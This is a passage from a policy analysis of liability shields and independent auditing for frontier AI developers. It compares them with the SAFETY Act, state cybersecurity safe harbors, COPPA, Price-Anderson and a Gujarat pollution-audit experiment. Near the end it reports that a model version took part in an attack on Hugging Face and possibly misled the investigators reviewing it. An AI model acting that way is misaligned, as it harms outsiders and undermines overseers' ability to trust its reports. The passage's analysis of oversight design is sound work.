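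The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities the suit names, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, which could cost much more than the penalties. No court has ruled on any of this.

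The invented example left out the cost of protecting against harm. According to the complaint, governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A hospital that buys better security because of frontier AI has already lost money, even if nobody ever attacks it, and would find it hard to recover that money in court.

Other governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida's ten-count suit, filed in June 2026, includes negligence and strict liability (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, mainly over claims that ChatGPT is safe, which the states call unfounded (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another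 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

Ball's exclusions for statutory claims and for a developer's own testing mean that the protection would not apply to California's case or to much of the other American states' case, so the private suits are a better measure of what it is worth. The allegations in the table come from Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

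| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Would a shield against misuse claims apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Florida State University shooting** | ChatGPT enabled the gunman's attack and failed to recognize the threat | Probably, because a user committed the crime |
| **Gates** | ChatGPT drew up a plan for a woman to poison her husband, who survived and is suing | Probably, for the same reason |
| **Greenwich, Connecticut** | ChatGPT worsened the mental illness of a man who killed his mother and himself | Unclear, because the suit blames the chatbot's design |
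| **Raine** | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life | Unclear; OpenAI blames his misuse, and his parents blame the chatbot |

In the Gates case, prosecutors dropped criminal charges against the wife for lack of evidence, so her husband may also struggle to prove what happened.

Under a liability shield, the outcome of a case like Raine could depend on the definition of misuse. OpenAI has argued that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. Today a jury can reject that argument. If OpenAI had a certificate and a full shield, and the court agreed that this was misuse, the parents' tort claim would fail.

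The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits in October, having already filed a dozen. If the plaintiffs won half of these 16 cases and each win cost OpenAI $10 million, an invented figure, the total would be $80 million. That would pay for the audit and safeguards in the earlier example for more than five years. The prospect of suits over injuries to individuals could therefore make protection from liability attractive, even though the prospect of a catastrophe would not.

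But the courts may decide that developers owe nothing in such cases. OpenAI told the Florida court in October that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, Law360, 2026). After the families amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court on November 25 to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). If other courts followed a ruling in OpenAI's favor, developers would get much of what the shield offers without accepting an audit. If the families won, the shield would become more valuable, and legislators could ask for more in return.

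### Caps, thresholds and punitive damages

A legislature could cap certified developers' damages, say at $500 million, instead of shielding them fully. The developer in the invented example would then pay $15 million for the audit and safeguards and $2.5 million in expected damages. The total is still less than $20 million, so it joins. The victims' expected loss falls from $20 million under the full shield to $17.5 million.

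However, the cap weakens the incentive to do more than the rules require. The extra $1 million measure would now save the developer only $500,000, so the developer would not buy it. With a cap above $1 billion, a developer that joined would buy the measure, but joining would then cost more than staying out. In this example, no cap would lead the developer both to join and to buy the measure, although with a lower cap it would still buy cheaper measures.

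Caps address one of Ball's complaints, that juries award unpredictable sums. He says tort law has become more coherent because of reforms since the 1980s, which include limits in many states on punitive damages and on compensation for things like pain. A patient with a lasting injury could lose a lot under such a limit, but she would lose less than under a full shield.

By contrast, Ball's suggested $500 million threshold would remove lawsuits over harms the developer could easily pay for and keep them for the largest harms, some of which it could not pay for. If protection ended at that threshold, it would be worthless against the $2 billion attack in the example, and the developer would not opt in unless it also faced many smaller claims. Shavell's reasoning suggests that the reverse arrangement would deter better, although the threshold does preserve claims worth billions that a large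 developer could still afford.

Relief from punitive damages alone would leave victims' compensation intact, but it might not persuade any developer to opt in. If the threat of punitive damages added $2 million a year to the developer's expected costs, removing it would save less than the $3 million audit costs. If the law also withheld the relief from reckless developers, as Ball's exceptions would, the relief would be worth almost nothing, because courts seldom award punitive damages for anything less than recklessness.

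## What opt-in schemes with legal protection have done in other industries

Connecticut's only reward for companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework is relief from punitive damages. Other American laws offer larger rewards for precautions, and some have been in force for decades. Only the SAFETY Act and the state cybersecurity laws closely resemble Ball's proposal, in which companies that choose to join gain protection from lawsuits by injured people. The children's privacy scheme instead protects websites that join from a regulator, and the nuclear scheme is mandatory for plants.

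| Scheme | Who checks the company | What it must meet | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFETY Act (2002)** | Department of Homeland Security | Evidence that its anti-terrorism product works | A cap on liability, or a near-complete defense |
| **Ohio Data Protection Act (2018)** | Nobody in advance; a court if someone sues | A recognized cybersecurity framework | An affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach |
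| **Children's privacy safe harbor** | Private bodies approved by the Federal Trade Commission | Rules at least as protective as the commission's own | Treatment as compliant with the commission's rule |
| **Price-Anderson Act (1957)** | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The conditions of a compulsory license | A cap on liability for each accident |

### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act because it feared that companies would hold back new security products. A scanner that missed a bomb could expose its maker to thousands of lawsuits. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews products and can limit what their sellers would owe after a terrorist attack.

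The criteria in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) include proof that the product is effective and a "substantial likelihood" that nobody would deploy it without the protection. The second criterion lets DHS avoid protecting products that would reach the market anyway. Ball's scheme has no such check, but DHS seems to apply its own loosely. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists awards from August and September 2026 for high-security fencing, an office tower in Manhattan and the Chicago White Sox's stadium, which the team would probably have guarded without the Act.

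DHS awards two levels of protection. Under the lower level, designation, the seller must carry an amount of liability insurance that DHS sets, and its total liability to the victims of an attack is capped at that amount. DHS can't demand more insurance than private insurers reasonably offer. Victims also can't win punitive damages, and any compensation they get from other sources reduces what the seller owes them.

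Certification, the higher level, adds a defense that normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. A victim can defeat this defense only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in giving DHS information about the product. Before certifying a product, DHS reviews whether it is safe, works as intended and matches the seller's own specifications, so the review combines a standards audit with a claims audit. The seller does the safety and hazard analyses itself.

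Under these terms, the hospital patient could sue a designated AI developer but would share its insurance payout with every other victim of the attack. A certified developer would probably owe her nothing unless it had deceived the reviewers.

Few companies applied at first. At a hearing in September 2006, Representative Mike Rogers said the number of applicants had "fallen well below expectations", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers debate anti-terrorism technology progress* (2006). A White House assessment counted 104 applications that year and 170 the next. FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) reports that DHS had made 240 awards by the end of 2008, and HSToday put the total above 1,000 after 15 years of approvals. That total is cumulative, so it overstates how many products are protected today. DHS still lists, for example, a detector for toxins and viruses whose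 award expired in 2011.

The best-known attempt to use the Act in court came from MGM, which had no award of its own. In October 2017 a gunman in an MGM hotel in Las Vegas fired on a concert crowd and killed dozens of people. More than 2,500 people brought claims against MGM, and in 2018 the company sued survivors to establish that the Act protected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). MGM relied on a certification held by Contemporary Services Corporation, a security firm it had hired. In ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, Brian Finch, a lawyer at Pillsbury, called the suit the first test of the Act and said he thought MGM was wrong.

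One obstacle was that the protection applies only to an act of terrorism, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the department had not classified the shooting as one. MGM's lawyer said no court had yet interpreted the Act, according to The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting*. In 2019 MGM agreed to pay the victims up to $800 million, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the Act covered the company.

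The companies with awards had accepted a government review to get legal protection, even though no judge had explained the limits of that protection. This supports Ball's argument that legal protection attracts volunteers, although some companies may have wanted the award mainly to impress customers.

It is much less clear whether the Act has made anybody safer. The program's public figures, in DHS's *SAFETY Act Metrics*, cover applications and review times. The White House assessment treated growth in applications as a sign that the program worked, and set a goal of 10% more each year. But the number of applications measures demand from companies and doesn't show whether the products stop attacks. No study appears to have compared places that use approved products with similar places that don't, and terrorist attacks are so rare that such a study might not detect an effect.

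DHS also approves products one at a time, so its review can miss what a company has done elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission accused the security company Evolv of making unsupported claims about how well its AI scanner detects weapons. In May 2026, DHS approved a different Evolv product, an X-ray system for bags. That product may work well, but a certifier that examined the whole company, as Ball and Brundage and colleagues propose for AI, would have had more reason to consider whether the company's claims were reliable.

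### Cybersecurity defenses without a certifier

Ohio gives companies a defense against some data-breach claims without making them pass an audit. To qualify under *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a Cleveland State University analysis of the law, counts ten such frameworks. If hackers steal customers' data, a company that qualifies has an affirmative defense to tort claims, but not to claims for breach of contract or under other statutes.

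The company doesn't need a certificate, so joining costs little beyond the security program itself. But it can't be sure it qualifies for legal protection until somebody sues and a judge decides, and by then it may have spent heavily on lawyers. The plaintiff's experts can argue that the program fell short of the framework or that the company didn't follow its program. A certificate could settle whether the company qualifies earlier, as long as the court accepted it without re-examining the program.

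The act also sets no minimum level of security. KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* stresses that companies can ignore the act without paying a fine. A careless company keeps the liability it already had, so the act relies on the risk of ordinary lawsuits to make its legal protection attractive.

In March 2021 Utah became the second state with a defense of this kind, according to the law firm Connell Foley. Utah withholds it from a company that knew of a specific threat and did not act on it within a reasonable time. A similar exception would improve a liability shield for AI. If a developer's engineers found a cheap precaution against a danger, the developer would lose its protection by ignoring the danger, even if the certifier's rules didn't mention the precaution. Developers might respond by looking for fewer dangers, so the certifier would also need to require a thorough search.

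Connecticut followed later in 2021 with a narrower protection. A company with a qualifying cybersecurity program avoids punitive damages after a data breach, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully or wantonly. Because of those exceptions, the law changes little for companies or victims. Several states now have some form of cybersecurity safe harbor, as Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* explains.

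Companies don't have to register to use these defenses, so the states have no list of participants. It's also unclear how often companies have won cases with them. Many lawsuits over data breaches settle, or fail because the plaintiffs can't prove that the theft harmed them, and then no court has to examine the company's security program.

Measuring the effect on security would be difficult even with a list. Insurers and large customers were already pressing companies to follow these frameworks, so a rise in their use in Ohio after 2018 would be weak evidence of the law's effect unless use had risen less among similar companies in states without such a defense. Data breaches are common, and state laws require companies to report many of them, so researchers could make that comparison more easily than for terrorism.

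### The children's privacy safe harbor

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule under it apply to websites whether or not they join a certification scheme. Sites aimed at children under 13 must tell parents what data they collect and get parents' verifiable consent before collecting it. A site can also join a program run by a private body that the FTC has approved. Each body writes its own guidelines, which must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule, and must independently assess its members.

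A site that fully follows its program's guidelines counts as compliant with the COPPA rule "for enforcement purposes", as the lawyers Millar and Marshall put it. Parents can't sue under COPPA itself, so the safe harbor doesn't take a COPPA claim away from them. The arrangement is closer to the European code of practice for AI than to Ball's shield, because a company that doesn't join must still obey the rule.

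The FTC's record shows that a government can remove a weak certifier, but that doing so may take a long time. The FTC approved Aristotle International as its fifth COPPA safe harbor program in 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves New COPPA Safe Harbor Program*. Early in 2021, the agency warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's reply did not satisfy the FTC, and agency staff said they would recommend revoking Aristotle's approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners could vote.

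The websites that had paid Aristotle lost their favorable treatment, including any that had followed the rules. This resembles the shared penalty that Ball relies on to keep developers away from lax certifiers. Yet Aristotle had attracted members for nine years, so they either didn't expect the penalty or didn't fear it much. Children's websites could also turn to six other approved programs.

Aristotle was the first program the FTC had removed in two decades. The others may have done their work well, but an earlier case suggests that the agency was also slow to use removal, its strongest power. In 2014 TRUSTe, another approved program, paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews of companies carrying its privacy seals. It stayed on the COPPA list.

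The evidence on children's privacy is discouraging. Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps for children in 2018 and found that most were potentially breaking COPPA. They saw no clear sign that industry self-regulation, including safe harbor certification, had raised standards. Their tests can't show how the same apps would have behaved without the programs, and companies that seek certification may differ from those that don't. But the researchers would probably have noticed if certification had made a large difference.

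The FTC has since tightened its supervision. Changes it adopted in 2025 require certifiers to publish lists of their members and report more to the agency, which should make it easier to count the members and test their products. In *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, BBB National Programs, one of the approved certifiers, welcomes the new duties and expects them to show that safe harbors are valuable. BBB National Programs has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders will be better able to check it under the new rules.

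### The nuclear bargain

In the 1950s, electric companies and reactor suppliers did not want to build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the industry pays the public after an accident (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). A plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both to operate and to be covered by the cap, so careless operators can't escape supervision by giving up the legal protection.

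The operators also accept more than ordinary liability in some respects. A reactor's owner is liable for all damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses, so victims have less to prove. Victims can still collect only up to a limit.

The money comes from two layers of insurance. Each site carries $500 million of cover from private insurers. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. For example, if an accident did $2 billion of harm, private insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay the other $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers can provide about $16.3 billion for one accident, which is also the industry's maximum liability.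 Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

Shared insurance gives every nuclear operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The insurance may not have been their main reason, because they also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

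No accident has used more than the first layer. Three Mile Island produced the most claims, which cost about $71 million. This good record is weak evidence of the cap's effect, because government inspectors supervised the plants throughout. A cap by itself would, if anything, make an operator spend less on preventing the worst accidents.

Critics call the cap a subsidy for that reason. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, so victims might have to rely on Congress for nearly half of their losses. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation and may be paid faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

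The act treats companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities differently. The government pays all the damages they owe for an accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations. A legislature that shielded AI developers from liability could likewise use fines to restore some of the lost deterrence.

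### What carries over to AI developers

The SAFETY Act is the best evidence that companies will submit to a review in exchange for protection from lawsuits. But its reviewers mostly ask sellers to prove that their products work, which sellers want to prove to customers anyway. A serious AI auditor might tell a developer to delay a profitable model or spend millions on new safeguards. The same legal protection could be too little to persuade developers to accept such demands.

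An approved bomb scanner is also meant to reduce a risk that terrorists create, so wider use should make the public safer if the scanner works, whereas a frontier model can create or increase the risk itself. Legal protection that brings a model to market sooner might save lives, for example through medical research, but it might also expose more people to attacks like the one on the hospital. Congress's reason for protecting scanner sellers therefore applies only partly to AI developers.

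AI also changes faster than stadium security. According to DHS's *Designations*, a full SAFETY Act designation normally lasts five years, and a product that a customer starts using in that time stays protected for as long as the customer uses it. If a legislature copied that rule for AI, a developer could keep its protection for an old model even after researchers found a serious flaw in it. Ball's proposed yearly audits would fit AI better, especially with an exception like Utah's for known dangers.

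Another difficulty is that AI has no settled standard. Ohio could point to frameworks that security professionals already used, and the FTC can compare a certifier's guidelines with its own rule. A commission overseeing AI certifiers under Ball's scheme would have no equivalent, so it would struggle more to prove that a certifier was too lenient. Aristotle remained an FTC-approved certifier for nine years even though the FTC had a public rule to judge it against.

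The insurance requirements in the SAFETY Act and the Price-Anderson Act would be worth copying. Both acts limit what victims can collect but ensure that some money is available, whereas the hospital patient could get nothing under Ball's shield. A nuclear-style pool would be harder to build because frontier AI has so few companies. To match the roughly $15 billion in the reactors' second layer of coverage, the six companies that signed the White House accord would each have to promise $2.5 billion. The pool would still cover only 1.5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

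The Congressional Research Service calls Price-Anderson's liability limits crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power, and the industry still considers them a condition of building new reactors. Frontier AI developers have built and sold their models without any comparable limit. A legislature that wanted these developers audited could require licenses and insurance, as it does for nuclear power, but would have much less reason to limit their liability.

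## Can an auditor paid by the developer be independent?

Illinois's SB 315 lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, and the certifiers in Ball's scheme would also depend on developers for business. Most private auditing works this way. An auditor that wants a client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

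### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit a plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar any auditor that filed false reports.

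Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 plants that the rules covered around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and put about half, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. The new system made four changes:

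- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the one it got.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to pay for real measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
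- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Some auditors probably never took measurements, because they usually charged less for an audit than it cost to do one.

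The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

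### Which change did the work?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made them more truthful. When that pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the first year, although something else could have changed for those plants at the same time. The repeat checks may also have had an effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too.

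The changes probably depend on each other, and a simple model shows why. Let V be the future profit an auditor expects from a client, and r the extra chance of losing that client after a harsh report. Let g be the chance that a regulator catches a lenient report, and L what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays if

gL > rV

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer is worth $10 million to its auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Honesty therefore has an expected cost of $3 million. An auditor caught being lenient would lose its license, which is worth $20 million. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, leniency has an expected cost of $400,000, so it is the more profitable choice. Raising that chance to 20% increases the expected cost of leniency to $4 million, which makes honesty more profitable.

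Random assignment reduces r almost to zero, but without checks the client could still bribe the auditor, or the auditor could skip the work and keep the fee. If auditors' work were checked but clients still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still win business. A legislature that copied only one of the four changes could not expect the results Gujarat got.

Repeat checks also suit pollution better than AI. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could repeat an auditor's ransomware tests or recalculate the computing power used in training, but would find it harder to check a judgment that managers take safety warnings seriously. Gujarat's regulator also sometimes acted on high pollution readings. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the study that filed audits.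 SB 315's fines are mild by comparison, so a more truthful audit in Illinois might change developers' behavior less.

### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can fail even if nobody proves they were lenient. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required a private certifier to approve the company's quality system, and manufacturers chose and paid their certifiers. PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which inspected it from 1997 until French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence.

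After PIP collapsed, patients sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV should have made surprise visits, tested some implants or read PIP's business records, which would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to do any of this, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also said that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could collect damages.

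Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV had such evidence. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court accepted that certifiers can in principle be liable to patients. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women. TÜV says that PIP deceived it too.

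The German result suggests that an AI auditor's liability would depend heavily on what the law requires it to examine. If a statute requires only a review of documents, an auditor that reviews them carefully may not be liable, even if the developer forged them. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make surprise visits at least once every five years. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list surprise inspections under AAL-4, the level they called infeasible in January 2026.

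### Goodwill, access and free credits

Besides fees, AI evaluators need developers to give them access to unreleased models and internal records, which a developer can usually refuse next time. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her that they worry about whether developers will "let us back in", and she asked what they avoid saying as a result.

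Nobody has measured how much this pressure changes what evaluators publish. It doesn't silence them completely, since METRublicly disagreed with Anthropic over an early warning threshold. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an evaluator that offends one loses a large part of its possible work, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could look for business at hundreds of other plants.

METR's inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free credits to use its models. The investigators had material on about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, far too much to read themselves in the six days the work took, so they used the credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read it. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators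 could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI was therefore the subject of the inquiry, its funder and the supplier of its main tool. The free credits don't show that METR went easy on the company. Few non-profits could spend $400,000 on a single incident, so the inquiry might have been much less thorough without the credits. Control over publication matters at least as much as money, but The Next Web does not report whether OpenAI could ask for changes before METR published.

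In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and that disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer give several groups the same access as its own safety staff. This would make leniency riskier, because if one group left out a serious problem, another might report it.

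### What the new laws require

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that a developer buys only to satisfy the White House accord, or an inquiry like METR's, could fall outside that definition.

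| Subject | What AB 1405 requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts of interest** | The auditor has no financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence | Reasonable pay from the developer, which does not count as such a tie by itself |
| **The auditor's own work** | The auditor does not assess anything it helped to design or run | Other services for the developer, if they don't impair independence |
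| **Past jobs** | Nobody joins the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months | Recent employees from unrelated parts of the company |
| **Future jobs** | Nobody seeks or accepts a job at the developer while working on the audit | Taking a job there as soon as the audit ends |
| **Records** | The auditor keeps its reports and supporting evidence for 10 years | Giving the report only to the developer |

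The rule on future jobs used to be stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) explains that the April 2025 version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, to prevent collusion. Frontier developers pay very well, so an auditor who hopes to join one has a reason to make a good impression.

Anyone can report a registered auditor to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

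A fee that depended on a favorable finding would presumably break AB 1405's rule on financial ties. Mondaq describes IVO status under SB 813 as a tier on top of registration, so the same rule should apply when IVOs do covered audits. IVOs must also report any funding sources that bear on their independence each year. SB 315 goes further and bans result-based fees and mutual financial interests outright. These rules address crude conflicts of interest, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again.

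Gujarat also had certified auditors and a penalty for false reports before the experiment, and its auditors still lied on a large scale. One reason may be that the regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly read them. California's registry could fail the same way if officials respond only to complaints, because the developer has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor and outsiders may never see the report.

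Sources disagree about when the registry will open. AB 1405 gives the state until January 1, 2029, but the Governor of California's September 2026 order moved the deadline to December 1, 2027. Mondaq gives both that date and May 1, 2027, but in the order the May date applies to the criteria for IVOs. The order does not bring forward the ban on unregistered audits, so registration will be optional for about 13 months.

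### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and repeat checks

According to CalMatters, California's November 2026 report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The report also proposes that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. In the model above, assigning evaluations lowers r, and the threat of losing a license raises L.

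Of the proposed remedies, assigning auditors to developers comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, but it would be harder for AI. The auditors in Gujarat were interchangeable, whereas an expert on biological weapons can't replace a specialist in computer security. The state could choose at random from the qualified teams in each field, if a field had more than one. Auditors would also need a legal right to see what they asked for, because a developer might show less to a team it did not choose. An auditor that relied on officials for work might also try to please them, which would worry anyone who shares Ball's fear of political interference.

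Pooling fees is a more modest change. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. She compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

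However, if developers choose which evaluators the fund pays, evaluators still have a reason to please them. Duflo and colleagues point out that a central fund without random assignment would leave plants free to shop for a favorable auditor. The fund also doesn't address access, so it wouldn't remove the soft pressure that Saurous described.

The November report's surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a public computing program, but the developer would still pay its auditor directly. Where audits are voluntary, the surcharge might lead developers to buy fewer of them.

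A third remedy is the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. Their model is the accounting board Congress created in 2002, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. It also did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of such a rule.

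An AI oversight board could copy Gujarat's repeat checks by having a second team redo a random fifth of each auditor's tests on the same version of the model. If an audit cost $1 million, this might add about $200,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Developers would probably object more to showing their secrets to another group of outsiders.

The European Union already has experts whom developers neither pick nor pay. In June 2026 it set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts under the AI Act, The Next Web reports. The panel can formally warn the European Commission about a dangerous model, which triggers the Commission's power to investigate. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts don't work inside the companies, so they may depend on others to notice a problem first.

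### Suing the auditor

If auditors had to pay for harm they carelessly failed to prevent, they would have another reason to be strict. American courts have been wary of such claims when the loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

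Courts have been more open to claims over physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried a magazine's seal of approval, and a California appeals court let her sue the publisher. She said she had relied on the seal, whereas the hospital patient has probably never heard of the developer's auditor. The patient might argue instead that the auditor took on a job meant to protect people like her. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older edition of the summary of American law, allows such claims in some circumstances, such as when the developer failed to take a precaution because it relied on the audit. The patient would still have to prove that a careful auditor would have found the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it.

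Many evaluators are small non-profits that could not pay a large judgment, so the threat of liability would mean little unless lawmakers required insurance. Heavy liability could also drive good auditors out of the field, or lead them to write reports too full of caveats to be useful. A narrower rule might hold auditors liable only if they were grossly negligent or concealed what they found.

An auditor's independence matters more if the law shields certified developers from liability. Under Ball's scheme, the patient could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence, so the certifier might be the only party left to sue. If the legislature protected the certifier as well, the patient would probably get nothing, and neither company would face a serious risk from her lawsuit.

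### Whom a safe harbor protects

Proposals for safe harbors in AI auditing cover several different people, and only some of them cost the patient anything.

| Who gets protection | From whom | What the patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers who test a model in good faith** | The developer, which might close their accounts or sue them | Nothing |
| **Auditors who publish honest criticism** | The developer, which might sue them over the report | Nothing |
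| **Auditors who do careless work** | People injured as a result | Any claim against the auditor |
| **Certified developers** | People their models injure | Some or all claims against the developer |

Bommasani and colleagues favored the first kind in their 2025 report for California. They wrote that companies "disincentivize safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers", as quoted in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. To test whether a chatbot will write ransomware, a researcher may have to break the developer's terms of use. The developer can then close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit under anti-hacking laws.

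This kind of protection needs limits too. A law could require researchers to tell the developer about a flaw before they publish it and to stay away from other people's data. The protection should not cover tests that damage outsiders, as OpenAI's tests did at Hugging Face.

AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report their own firm for breaking the law's rules, but not if they reveal a danger at the developer. The November report recommends extending California's existing protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, which might cover some of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who saw a developer remove a serious finding from a report could then go to the state with less fear of retaliation.

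## Are mandatory audits carried out, and are there enough auditors?

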